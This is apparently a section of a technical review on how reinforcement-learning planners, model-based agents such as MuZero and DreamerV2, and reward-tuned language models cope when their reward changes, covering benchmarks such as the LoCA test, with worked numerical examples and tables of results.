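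Planners that work from camera images usually score a plan by a distance too. An encoder network turns the current image and a picture of the goal into lists of numbers, called latent states. The world model predicts the latent state at the end of each plan, and the plan that ends closest to the goal's latent state scores best. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) keeps the encoder and the world model fixed after training, so the goal picture affects the robot's actions only through this distance.

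Searching again after every action keeps small prediction errors from adding up. If the cart slips more than expected and stops at 2.5, the next search starts from 2.5 and plans the remaining half unit.

### What one decision costs

A planner that tests batches of plans over several rounds makes one prediction for each step of every plan. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes such a planner for V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for controlling a robot arm. The planner draws 800 plans in each of 10 rounds and looks one step ahead, so it makes 800 × 10 × 1 = 8,000 predictions per action. A policy network would need one pass through the network. On a single graphics processor, the planner takes 16 seconds to choose an action.

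The same search took 4 minutes per action with Cosmos, a model that generates video, even though it used only 800 predictions. That is about 0.3 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.002 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts a latent state rather than an image.

Looking further ahead takes more computation. With the same settings, a ten-step search would need 80,000 predictions, and the number of possible plans would grow much faster than the number of predictions. If the robot had 10 possible actions at each step, there would be 10 one-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans, so 800 random plans would cover almost none of the ten-step plans.

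*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the running times of a planner and a policy on a small navigation task. A 200-step episode took 13.44 seconds with the planner and 0.12 seconds with the policy, or about 0.067 and 0.0006 seconds per decision. The planner draws 500 plans at a time. If it looks 16 steps ahead, the length its model was trained on, each batch requires 8,000 predictions. The planner was only about 110 times slower than the policy, probably because the processor can evaluate many plans in parallel.

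A planner needs this extra computing time at every decision, while a designer retrains a policy only once for each change of reward. Over a million decisions, Sobal and colleagues' planner would take about 18.5 hours longer than their policy. If retraining took less time than that, it would reduce the total computing time, but the agent would have no good policy for the new reward until retraining had made progress.

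### Planning compared with goal-conditioned and zero-shot agents

Sobal and colleagues also tested how well planning works when the agent learns from recorded experience without rewards. They generated 23 datasets in two kinds of simulated maze and compared six methods. Four were goal-conditioned policies, which take the goal as an input. The fifth was HILP, a zero-shot method that follows directions on a learned map. The sixth was their own planner, PLDM, which learns to predict latent states and searches for plans that bring the agent closer to the goal.

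In the main test, the agent sees a picture of two rooms joined by a door and has 200 steps to reach a random point in the other room. Every method learned from 3 million recorded steps. In the good dataset, the recorded agent covered long distances, and about 35 per cent of its runs passed through the door. In a restricted dataset, every run stayed within one room. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

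| Method | Type | Good data | No runs through the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILP | Zero-shot | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HIQL | Goal-conditioned | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| GCIQL | Goal-conditioned | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| CRL | Goal-conditioned | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCBC | Goal-conditioned | 86.0 | 8.4 |
| PLDM | Planner | 79.6 | 34.4 |

With good data, the planner did worst of all the methods. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it gains less from skilful runs because it learns only how the environment responds to actions, while the other methods also learn what to do. When the data had no runs through the door, the planner did better than the goal-conditioned methods but far worse than HILP. The goal-conditioned methods take their training goals from the same run as the starting point, so they had never trained on reaching a goal in the other room.

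Trained on only a few thousand recorded steps, the planner succeeded almost half the time, more often than the other methods. The planner and HILP were also the most robust when the data came from random movements, which took the agent only about 10 pixels across a 64-pixel picture in a typical run. Such data is enough to train a transition model because it still shows what each action does.

These tests change the goal, but the goal-conditioned agents were already trained to reach a given goal. In a stricter test, Sobal and colleagues had the agent avoid a second agent instead. The second agent chased the first by the shortest route, and the first had to stay at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps. They gave the planner the chaser's position as its goal and reversed the sign of the score, so that it looked for plans ending far from the chaser. For HILP, they reversed the direction of travel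 on its map. Neither agent was trained further. The planner escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance. The goal-conditioned agents could not be tested this way because they accept only places to reach.

This is direct evidence that a planner can follow a new kind of reward immediately, but the new reward was easy to specify. It used the same distance as the old task, with the opposite sign, so the latent state already contained everything needed to compute it.

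Another experiment tested the agents in mazes with layouts absent from the training data. All six methods had succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time when trained and tested on a single layout. In new mazes, the planner reached goals after training on as few as five layouts, while the other methods failed. New walls change the transitions, and the methods in the previous section cannot adapt to such a change. The planner could adapt because its model predicts movement from a picture of the maze. The model was also a convolutional network, which applies the same local rule everywhere in the picture, so part of the planner's advantage may come from the choice of network.

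### Robots that plan towards a picture

V-JEPA 2-AC learned from less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of the arm's movements. The video had no rewards or labels for the task or success. The researchers then used the model to control arms in two labs that did not appear in the video, giving it pictures of the goal for each task. They compared it with Octo, a policy that learned by imitating demonstrations and also takes a goal picture as input. The table averages ten trials per task in each lab.

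| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup while holding it | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box while holding it | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The two systems differ in their networks and training data as well as in whether they plan, so planning may explain only part of the difference in their results. People also did some of the planning in the pick-and-place tasks by giving the robot three pictures, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The robot worked towards each picture for a fixed number of steps. There were 18 steps in total, and at 16 seconds of computation each, they take almost five minutes.

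A later system planned with only the final picture. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained world models on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. On a real arm, their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, grasped an object in 67 per cent of trials, lifted one in 50 per cent, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27 per cent. Planning took several seconds even with several processors in parallel.

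Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a policy that takes written instructions. It succeeded in 53 per cent of pick-and-place trials, but only 5 per cent of grasping trials and 0 per cent of lifting trials. They suspect it did worse on these tasks because instructions such as "lift" were rare in its training data, which mostly shows objects being moved from place to place. The planner does not depend on how instructions are worded. However, Zholus and colleagues caution against comparing the systems directly, because they differed in training and in how they received their goals.

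### Old values at the end of a search

Neither robot planner had trained for an earlier reward. A planner that has done so may still act on the old reward, most directly through the stored value that, as described earlier, many planners add at the end of a plan. When a designer supplies a new reward, the score of a plan with H steps becomes

score = Σₜ γᵗ r_new(sₜ, aₜ) + γᴴ V_old(s_H)

where the sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1. The new reward affects only the sum.

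In the three-state problem, suppose the exit reward at L falls from 10 to 2 and the planner looks one step ahead. Neither turn gives a reward, so the planner compares 0.9 × 10 = 9 for turning left with 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for turning right. It still turns left, even though it has the new reward function and a perfect transition model. A two-step search includes the exit rewards, so it gives 1.8 for left and 4.5 for right.

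If there are three corridor states between S and L, the search has to cover five steps to reach the exit. A four-step search ends at L, where the old value of 10 makes turning left worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56, so the planner turns left. After one step into the corridor, its next four-step search reaches the exit and uses the new reward of 2, but this is too late if the agent can't turn back.

In long tasks, most of the score may come from the stored value. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the first five steps contribute 4.9 per cent of the total value and the first 16 steps 14.9 per cent. A search would need to look 69 steps ahead for the new reward to account for half of the total.

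Leaving out the stored value removes the old reward but makes the planner short-sighted. In the three-state problem, a one-step search would then score both turns at 0. Searching further ahead avoids this, provided the model's predictions stay accurate. Zholus and colleagues tested this on a task where a robot had to reach around a kitchen appliance. When the models had been trained to predict only two steps from their own outputs, larger models often did worse than smaller ones. After a final stage of training on ten-step predictions and sharper images, performance improved reliably with size, although the robot still got stuck on the wrong side of the appliance when the model had fewer than 300 million parameters.

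Another remedy is to evaluate the states where the search stops with a value that the agent can recompute for the new reward. Successor features provide such a value for a fixed policy, which corrects the one-step search after the reward at L's exit falls to 2. The one-step search still misses a rise in the reward at exit b, but a two-step search finds it by comparing the exits directly.

*VJEPA* (2026) describes earlier work, for rewards that consist of reaching a goal, that trains the latent space so that distances approximate a goal-conditioned value function. The distance to a goal behind a wall is then large even if the goal looks close in the image. Because the goal is an input to this function, the value changes when the goal changes.

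A designer can also retrain the value function on outcomes predicted by the world model. This needs no new steps in the environment, but the planner has to wait for the training or use the old values in the meantime.

Stored policies can cause the same trouble at the start of a search. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palafox and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) builds on TD-MPC2, a planner that uses a stored policy to supply candidate actions and a stored value function to help score them. If the cart's policy learned to reach a goal at 3, its candidates will be near 3.75 when the new goal requires −3.75. Adding random candidates helps, but they are less likely to include a good plan when plans are long. *V-JEPA 2* proposes training a policy to start the search so that planning is faster, but that policy would have to cover the new goals as well.

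If the agent has to discover the new reward, its learned reward predictor will also be out of date. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil correct it by training a second network that takes a few episodes from the changed environment and outputs small adjustments to the weights of the whole world model, including the parts that predict rewards and values. They tested this method on simulated walking and manipulation tasks where the robot's body, the transitions or the reward changed. With only seconds of new data, the method did better than retraining the world model by gradient descent or giving the model the same data as an extra input.

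The second network has learned to adapt only within a known family of environments, so the adaptation is itself amortised. In the experiments, the new data also came from random actions, so it would probably not include a new reward in a place that random actions seldom reach.

### Gaps in the data behind the model

Like retraining on old experience, planning with a world model requires data on the behaviour the new reward favours. If the old policy never took exit b, the model may not predict correctly where it leads, and giving the planner the exit's new reward of 20 won't fix that. When Sobal and colleagues' dataset lacked runs through the door, the planner's success rate fell by more than half.

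A search can make such errors worse because it picks the plan with the highest predicted score. Suppose 500 plans are equally good and the errors in their scores are random, with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest score will look about 3 units better than it is. Errors are usually largest for unfamiliar actions, so a planner may prefer those actions. The V-JEPA 2-AC planner limits each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger movements were uncommon in its training data.

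Some methods estimate where a model is unreliable by training several models on the same data and measuring how much their predictions disagree. MOPO, cited by Sobal and colleagues, uses this disagreement to keep a policy close to familiar behaviour. A planner can also subtract a penalty for disagreement from its scores. The penalty protects the planner from false predictions, but it also discourages the agent from taking exit b for the first time.

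Before the new reward arrives, the designer can have the agent explore unfamiliar situations without a task reward, for example by rewarding it for reaching places where its models' predictions differ, and train the world model on the resulting data. Sobal and colleagues cite ExORL, in which ordinary algorithms learned tasks well from such data without further interaction.

Random actions are an easier way to explore, but they may not be enough. In Sobal and colleagues' random datasets, every run began at a random location, so short, aimless runs could still cover both rooms. A robot that acts randomly but always starts from its charging station would mostly collect records of the area around the station.

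### What the latent state leaves out

A planner can only score what its model predicts. If the model's latent state omits colour, as the features of the coin-collecting network described earlier did, the planner cannot score a red cup above a blue one, however long it searches. World models that learn only to predict rewards and values are especially prone to this problem, because they may discard anything that did not affect the old reward.

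An encoder trained without rewards avoids favouring one task, but it still has to learn which details to keep. If it gave every image the same latent state, prediction would be trivial but planning would be impossible, because every plan would end at distance 0 from the goal. To prevent this, Sobal and colleagues train the encoder to keep its latent states varied over time and to preserve enough information to infer the action between one state and the next. Both requirements favour information about things that change or that the agent can affect over fixed details such as the colour of a wall.

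*V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that such a model is limited by the information in its latent states. Its encoder learned from a large collection of general video, so it probably retains many details that no robot task has needed yet. A designer can check for a particular detail, such as the colour of a cup, by training a small network to recover it from the latent states. If the network can't recover it, the encoder needs more training, and the world model must then learn to predict the new latent states.

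The designer's goal specification can also leave things out. In *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026), the model receives camera and touch data, but the planner scores plans by comparing the predicted visual result with a goal picture. A picture can show an egg in a robot's hand but not how hard the hand should squeeze. For a reward that depends on pressure, the designer would have to add predicted touch to the score or train a separate reward predictor on labelled examples.

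### Between a policy and a planner

Marino and colleagues' iterative optimiser, described earlier, takes more computation than one pass through a policy but less than making thousands of predictions. It runs for about five rounds, each requiring a pass through its network and a gradient from the value estimate. In their tests, it was about ten times as efficient at improving the objective as the cross-entropy method or Adam.

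The optimiser also improved its answers when given five more rounds than it had used in training, so it had learned more than a fixed sequence of corrections. When it started from different points, it sometimes found two separate groups of good actions, whereas an ordinary policy network would have settled on one. Better optimisation made little direct difference to the rewards of trained agents. Marino and colleagues conclude that it helped mainly during training, by leading the agent to explore more promising actions.

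When Marino and colleagues tested new objectives, they replaced the estimate of Q but kept the task the same, so the simulated robot still had to run forwards. They describe new tasks and goals as an opportunity for the method but did not test them.

The result may not carry over fully, because the optimiser receives the state as well as the gradient. Marino and colleagues note that the state is technically redundant, since the objective already depends on it, but that including it can improve performance. The optimiser could therefore learn which actions are usually good in each state and use the gradient only for small corrections. This would improve performance while the task stays the same, but make it worse when a new reward favours different actions.

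A better test would train the optimiser on running forwards and then give it an objective for running backwards, calculated with a world model and the new reward. Comparing the result with a cross-entropy search on the same objective would show how much the optimiser still depends on the old task. Repeating the test without the state as an input would show whether that input causes the dependence.

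## Model-based agents that failed to follow a reward change

A planner that isn't given the new reward must discover it by acting and correct its own model. Several well-known model-based agents failed a simple test of this. They had learned to predict the results of their actions, but when one reward shrank, they did not switch to the other, which was now larger.

### A change seen from one place

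van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, introduced the test, which they call Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two end points far apart. Reaching the first, T1, gives a reward of 4, reaching the second, T2, gives 2, and everything else gives 0. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment until it has learned the task. The reward at T1 then falls to 1, and every new episode starts in a small zone around T1. The agent cannot leave this zone, so it sees the new reward many times and sees nothing else. The researchers then start it in other places and check whether it heads for T2.

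The simplest environment is a grid of 25 by 4 squares with γ = 0.97. Since 0.97²³ is just under one half, a reward twice as large is worth up to 22 extra steps. The agent should therefore go to T1 from nearly every square before the change. After one reward changes, it should go to T2 from nearly every square outside the zone, so the best action is different almost everywhere.

This is Change 1 in the three-state problem, with the agent placed repeatedly at L. In that case, the Q-learner never corrected its value for turning left. To pass the LoCA test, an agent has to notice the change, correct its reward prediction for T1, remember what it learned about T2, and apply the correction to places it is not visiting. A planner given the new reward function only has to do the last. The test is easy in that the agent doesn't have to explore, because the researchers put it right where the reward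 has changed.

The 2020 version measured how long an agent took to recover once it could move around the whole environment again. An agent that failed every check for 2,000 training steps and then passed them all would score 2,000, and an ideal planner would score 0. The table compares these scores with those of agents that learned the new task from scratch. Sarsa, a model-free method, resembles Q-learning but updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next. The version used here, Sarsa(λ), also passes each correction back over many recent steps.

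| Task and method | From scratch | After learning the old task and seeing the change |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: planner that recalculates all values | 7,290 | 0 |
| Grid: planner that updates only the current state | 10,250 | 1,720 |
| Grid: Sarsa | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Grid: Q-learning | 68,250 | 39,520 |
| Mountain Car: Sarsa | 12,550 | 7,300 |
| Mountain Car: MuZero, best setting | 15,210 | 2,240 |

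The full planner still passed with a score of 0 when it learned ten times more slowly, so an agent that plans well can pass even if it learns slowly. MuZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, learns a model and uses it to search a tree of possible moves. In Mountain Car, it had to drive an underpowered cart either to the top of a hill (T1) or to a near standstill in the valley (T2). After the reward changed, it recovered sooner than Sarsa but did not switch goals at once, and doubling its search from 50 to 100 simulated continuations made little difference. PlaNet, another model-based agent, could not learn the original task, so van Seijen and colleagues could not score it.

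Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, objected to this measure because almost any learning method will recover once the agent can go everywhere again, and good exploration or a good representation can speed up recovery as much as planning can. They therefore tested agents during the period of confinement, and passed an agent only if it came close to the best possible return both before and after the change.

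### Three nearly identical planners

Wan and colleagues reused the grid, but gave each move a 25 per cent chance of going in a random direction. They compared three planners that store their models and state values in tables. Each planner updates one state value per step and chooses actions by looking ahead with its model and adding the stored value of the state it would reach. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only one adapted to the reward change.

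| Method | Model predicts | State it updates | Behaviour after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | One step ahead | Chosen at random | Heads for T2 |
| mb-1-c | One step ahead | The current one | Mostly moves back and forth |
| mb-2-r | Two steps ahead | Chosen at random | Mostly moves back and forth |
| Sarsa | No model | States just visited | Heads for T1 |

A corridor leading to T1 shows why an agent might move back and forth. This example uses γ = 0.9 and ignores random moves. State Z is inside the zone, one step from T1. States X, Y and W are outside it, two, three and four steps from T1. After the original training, their values are 4 at Z, 3.6 at X, 3.24 at Y and 2.92 at W. During the confinement, mb-1-c updates only the state it is in, so it lowers the value of Z to 1 and leaves the other three values unchanged.

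The researchers now start the agent at X, with learning switched off for the test. Moving forward to Z scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and moving back to Y scores 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92, so the agent moves back. At Y, moving forward to X scores 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, and moving back to W scores 0.9 × 2.92 = 2.62, so the agent moves forward. It alternates between X and Y until the episode ends and collects no reward.

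Sarsa has no model to look ahead with, so the correction at Z does not affect its choice at X. It goes to T1 as before and collects a reward of 1. Its policy had not adapted at all, but it scored above two of the planners because going to the wrong end point gives more reward than going to neither.

mb-1-r has the same one-step model as mb-1-c and makes the same number of updates. Because it picks states at random, it also updates X, Y and W while the agent is confined. An update at X lowers its value from 3.6 to 2.92, the score for moving back to Y. Later updates lower the values of X, Y and W further, since each is now a discounted copy of a neighbour's value. Eventually the route to T2 scores higher and the agent turns round.

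The failure of mb-1-c illustrates the first of four causes that Wan and colleagues identify, which is that the agent updates its value function only at its current state. The failure also supports their objection to the 2020 measure. A planner of almost the same kind had looked good on the original grid, losing only 1,720 steps compared with Sarsa's 14,920, but it recovered by revisiting the rest of the grid.

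### Predictions that contain the old policy

The second cause explains why mb-2-r failed. Its model takes a state and one action, and predicts where the agent will be after two steps. The second step depends on a second action, which the model does not receive, so its prediction reflects the actions the agent usually took in training.

Suppose the agent is halfway between the end points and evaluates a step towards T2. In training, its next step would almost always have been back towards T1. The model predicts that the agent will end up back where it was, so moving towards T2 appears to achieve nothing. Updating more states does not help, because every update uses the same prediction. A successor table has a similar weakness, because it also predicts the future under one policy.

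van Seijen and colleagues had measured this effect on the original grid. Models that predicted one, two and five steps ahead lost about 43,000, 40,000 and 35,000 steps when learning the new task from scratch, so longer predictions helped. After the change, they lost 1,680, 24,870 and 34,770. The five-step model gained nothing at all from having learned the environment beforehand.

### Why MuZero did not pass

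MuZero's transition model predicts one step at a time, so it does not have the fault of mb-2-r. Wan and colleagues attribute MuZero's failure partly to the first cause. MuZero trains its value function on stored games, in which each position is saved with the value that a search calculated when the agent was there. While the agent is confined near T1, the stored values for other places stay the same, so training keeps fitting the network to the old values.

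That explanation depends on how MuZero is set up. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes "reanalyse", which repeats the search on old games with the latest network and replaces the stored values. With this procedure, a correction near T1 could gradually reach other states, though this would still depend on the accuracy of MuZero's model, which is of an unusual kind.

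MuZero's model learns to predict future rewards, values and the results of its own searches, but not the next state or observation. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of such models. They call a learned model, with reward r̃ and transitions p̃, value equivalent to the environment if

Σₐ π(a | s) [ r̃(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p̃(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ] = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

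in every state, for every policy π in a chosen set and every function v in another chosen set. In other words, the learned model and the real environment produce the same Bellman updates. The model may be wrong about anything that doesn't affect those updates.

Value-equivalent models can make better use of a network's limited capacity. A network may be too small to predict every detail of the next state, and Grimm and colleagues prove that fitting the transitions as closely as possible can miss a value-equivalent model that the network could have represented. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also cites the ability of such models to ignore parts of the environment unrelated to the task as an advantage.

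The ignored parts may matter after the reward changes. In the three-state problem, the old values of L and R are 10 and 5. A false model might predict that turning right leads to L half the time and ends the episode otherwise. Under the old values, this model scores turning right at 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, the same as the true model does. If the reward for exiting at L falls to 2, turning left is worth 1.8 and turning right is still worth 4.5. But the false model now scores turning right at 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, so a planner using it turns left even if it plans with the new reward.

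Requiring a model to be correct for more policies and more functions rules out more false models. Suppose the rewards are known on the grid of 100 squares and 4 moves. The model must be correct for 50 independent functions and for four policies that between them cover every move. The set of acceptable transition tables can still have up to 20,000 dimensions, according to Grimm and colleagues' bound. With 100 independent functions, only the true table remains. An agent that trains for one reward usually encounters only the value functions of its own successive policies, which may be a narrow selection.

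Jinke He and colleagues tested how accurately MuZero's learned model evaluates policies other than its own. They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for various policies with the rewards those policies actually received. The model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies well, and it got worse as a policy differed more from the one that had collected the data, as a policy suited to a new reward would.

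MuZero's search partly avoids the problem by favouring familiar actions. At each point in the tree, it explores the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where π(a) is the probability that the stored policy gives to the action, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total for all actions and c is about 1.25. After 50 simulations, an untried action with a probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of about 4.4. At a probability of 0.001, the bonus is about 0.009, so the search may never try it. This keeps the search where the model is accurate, which is useful while the task stays the same. After a change of reward, it also keeps the search close to the old policy.

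In the 2020 experiments, how well MuZero adapted depended on how much random noise was added to the policy's probabilities at the start of each search. With three-step training sequences, a noise fraction of 0.1 gave a loss of 5,930 steps, and a fraction of 0.2 gave a loss of 2,240. At 0.6 and above, the agent no longer learned the correct policy. He et al. speculate that the model mainly gives MuZero a more powerful way to represent its policy and values, since it supports only limited improvement by planning.

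### Too much old data, or too little

PlaNet and DreamerV2 predict images as well as rewards, so their models should retain more information about the environment than MuZero's does. PlaNet chooses each action by planning with the cross-entropy method. DreamerV2 trains a policy and a value function on sequences generated by its world model, then uses the policy to act.

Wan and colleagues tested both agents on a simulated two-joint arm, which the agents saw as 64-by-64-pixel images. The arm had to touch one of two targets in opposite corners. To get PlaNet to learn the original task reliably, the researchers had it draw 4,000 plans in each of 25 rounds and look 50 steps ahead, or 5 million predictions per decision. Neither agent adapted when the reward at the first target fell, although the researchers tried a range of settings for each.

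One version of each agent kept all its experience in a replay buffer. Its world model kept training on old records of T1 with a reward of 4 as well as new ones with a reward of 1, so it predicted a reward between the two. If a fraction p of the T1 records are old, a network that fits the average will predict 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. Ignoring distance, the agent should prefer T2 only once this prediction falls below T2's reward of 2, which requires fewer than a third of the T1 records to be old. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) reports a later test of DreamerV2 in which the prediction for T1 was still around 2.5 at the end of the confinement.

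After the confinement, Wan and colleagues let the agents with full buffers train everywhere again. Both continued to perform poorly, and DreamerV2 was still going to the worse target after much longer training.

For the other version, the researchers told the program when the reward changed. It emptied the buffer and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement, all inside the zone. The world model now predicted the reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the network shares its weights between regions and has no old records left to correct the errors. (Loss of plasticity, described earlier, is a different problem.)

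Interference from old data and forgetting without it are the third and fourth causes, and changing the size of the buffer reduces one but worsens the other. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues saw both in a single run on an 8 by 8 grid. With a buffer of 900,000 records, their agent came close to the best return soon after the change, when the buffer held many new records of T1 and still had some old records of everywhere else. Its performance then declined as new records from the zone replaced the old ones.

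These results provide little evidence about a planner that receives its new reward from a designer. In PlaNet and DreamerV2, the world model predicts the reward along with its other outputs, so the reward prediction is subject to the same interference and forgetting. A separate reward function, supplied as a formula, would avoid the interference, but the transition model could still forget if the agent kept training in one place.

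### Three repairs

Wan and colleagues first made an agent that passes the test by using linear Dyna instead of neural networks. Dyna uses a model's predictions as extra training data for stored values, and in linear Dyna both the model and the values are weighted sums of features. They used tile coding, in which each feature is active only in a small region, so training near T1 barely changes predictions elsewhere.

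The original linear Dyna still failed, because it updated values for artificial combinations of features that corresponded to no real state. The repaired version, adaptive linear Dyna, instead updates the values of states the agent has visited, which it draws from a buffer. Old entries are harmless because they record only the state, and the model supplies the current reward. But the buffer has to be large, or states from the zone soon fill it and the agent repeats the mistake of mb-1-c. In Mountain Car, adaptive linear Dyna came close to the best return after the change, even when half of its actions were replaced by random ones. A version with neural networks did not come close to that return, and with longer training it completely forgot the reward at T2.

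Deep networks passed the test once Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed which records the buffer deletes. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest record when full. Theirs deletes the oldest record in the new record's neighbourhood, if that neighbourhood already has enough records. New records of T1 therefore replace old records of T1, and the records of T2 stay.

The program has to identify which states are neighbours, and it can't rely on how similar their images look, because states that look alike may be far apart in the environment. At the start, it trains a network on random movement to give similar outputs for states one action apart and different outputs for other states. It then uses the distance between outputs as a measure of distance in the environment.

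PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences, so deleting one record would break a sequence. The program instead keeps the sequence and blanks out the outdated reward, so the transitions remain available for training. With this buffer, both agents came close to the best return on the arm task. DreamerV2 also did so when the two targets moved to new positions in every episode. On the 8 by 8 grid, a simpler deep agent passed with about 25,600 records, while the best ordinary buffer held 1.8 million and failed.

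The method learns distances from random movement, which must cover the environment well enough, and then keeps those distances fixed. If a wall appeared, neighbouring states might no longer be neighbours, and the buffer would delete the wrong records. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that the arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a target. Longer tasks might require better planning as well as better data.

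*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) describes another approach, in which the program groups states by the rewards they give and assigns a separate world model to each group. In every run it found three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. When a classifier detects a reward that doesn't fit, the program deletes the affected group's records and retrains only that group's model. The other models keep what they have learned because their weights don't change.

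Three complete models took three times as much memory and time as one. A smaller version uses about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent. It shares one network, gives each group its own output for reward, and after a change freezes everything except the output that needs correcting. Both versions adapted much faster than the agent with local forgetting. The results were similar when Alver and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, and when they also made the zone around T1 slippery after the change.

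Grouping states by reward suits this test unusually well because the change affects exactly one group. If a new reward instead appeared at one spot in the large region that used to give none, the program would treat the whole region as the group to correct and delete all its records, though most would still be right. Local forgetting would delete only the records near that spot.

### Later agents

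All these agents are several years old. A search in October 2026 found no LoCA test of DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 or any later agent. The Dreamer agents in Alver and colleagues' comparison build on the 2023 experiments, which used DreamerV2. The results therefore show how these particular designs failed, but don't establish that current ones would fail.

Related tests suggest that the difficulty persists. *Mars* (2024) tested a DreamerV3 agent trained in the survival game Crafter on versions of the game with altered rules. Its average reward was 11.5 in the ordinary game, 5.3 when the terrain behaved differently and 1.2 when three kinds of rule had changed. These changes affect much more than one reward, so they test general adaptation. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) changed the reward by changing the target speed of simulated running robots, and reports failures of an ordinary Dreamer agent. It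 also proposes giving older transitions less influence in a variant that infers the current task from recent experience.

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) applies a similar remedy to DreamerV3. The agent monitors the prediction error of its world model, and when the error indicates a change, it discards old records and keeps the part of the network that interprets images. The experiments test changes in transitions. In the LoCA test, discarding old records everywhere would bring back the forgetting that Wan and colleagues observed, because the agent could not collect new records outside the zone.

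The LoCA test also leaves out the common difficulty of finding the change. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, trained agents in a maze where lava ended the episode with a penalty, then made the lava safe to cross. DreamerV2 never found the shortcut across it, although a model-free PPO agent and Balloch's own agent, which learns explicit rules, did. When safe lava instead became harmful, DreamerV2 adapted faster than PPO. It encountered this change at once because its usual route no longer worked, but when the lava became safe, it could not discover the shortcut by following its usual route.

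*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) takes the LoCA results as evidence that learning a model and using it to search or generate experience does not guarantee that an agent can revise the outdated part of its knowledge while keeping the rest. It also describes the test as narrow, because only one local reward changes and the environment resets after every episode. An agent in continuous use would have to make many such revisions without a researcher placing it where each change occurred.

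## Language models tuned to a reward model

A language model is a policy. Its state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the network outputs a probability for every next token. Developers first train a base model to predict large amounts of text, then often tune it with reinforcement learning. The reward may come from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, or from a program that checks solutions in mathematics or code. Like other stored policies, the tuned model runs without the reward, so a later change to the reward does not change the model's behavior.

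The developers have some advantages over someone retraining a robot. They usually still have the base model, and they can describe a new goal in the prompt.

### The penalised reward

Tuning for reward alone pushes a model towards producing only its highest-scoring answer. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the penalised reward for an answer y as

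r′(y) = r(y) + β [ log π₀(y) − log π(y) ]

Here π₀(y) is the base model's probability of giving the answer, π(y) is the tuned model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer loses reward if tuning has made it more likely and gains reward if tuning has made it less likely. Averaged over the tuned model's answers, the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, the same measure of departure that Todorov used for his agents. The best tuned model is

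π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no other model does as well. For any model π, the average penalised reward works out as

β [ log Z − KL(π ‖ π*) ]

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is 0 if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximum.

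Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and a new reward reverses the old ranking.

| Answer | Base probability | Old reward | Tuned to old reward, β = 1 | Tuned to old reward, β = 0.25 | New reward | Tuned to new reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.0008 | 2 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.04 |

With β = 1, for example, answer C has a weight of 0.2 × e² = 1.48 under the old reward. The three weights add up to 2.79, so C has a probability of 0.53. This model averages 0.65 under the new reward, while a model tuned to the new reward would average 1.74. The untuned base model would average 1.3, so in this example tuning to the old reward gives a worse result than no tuning.

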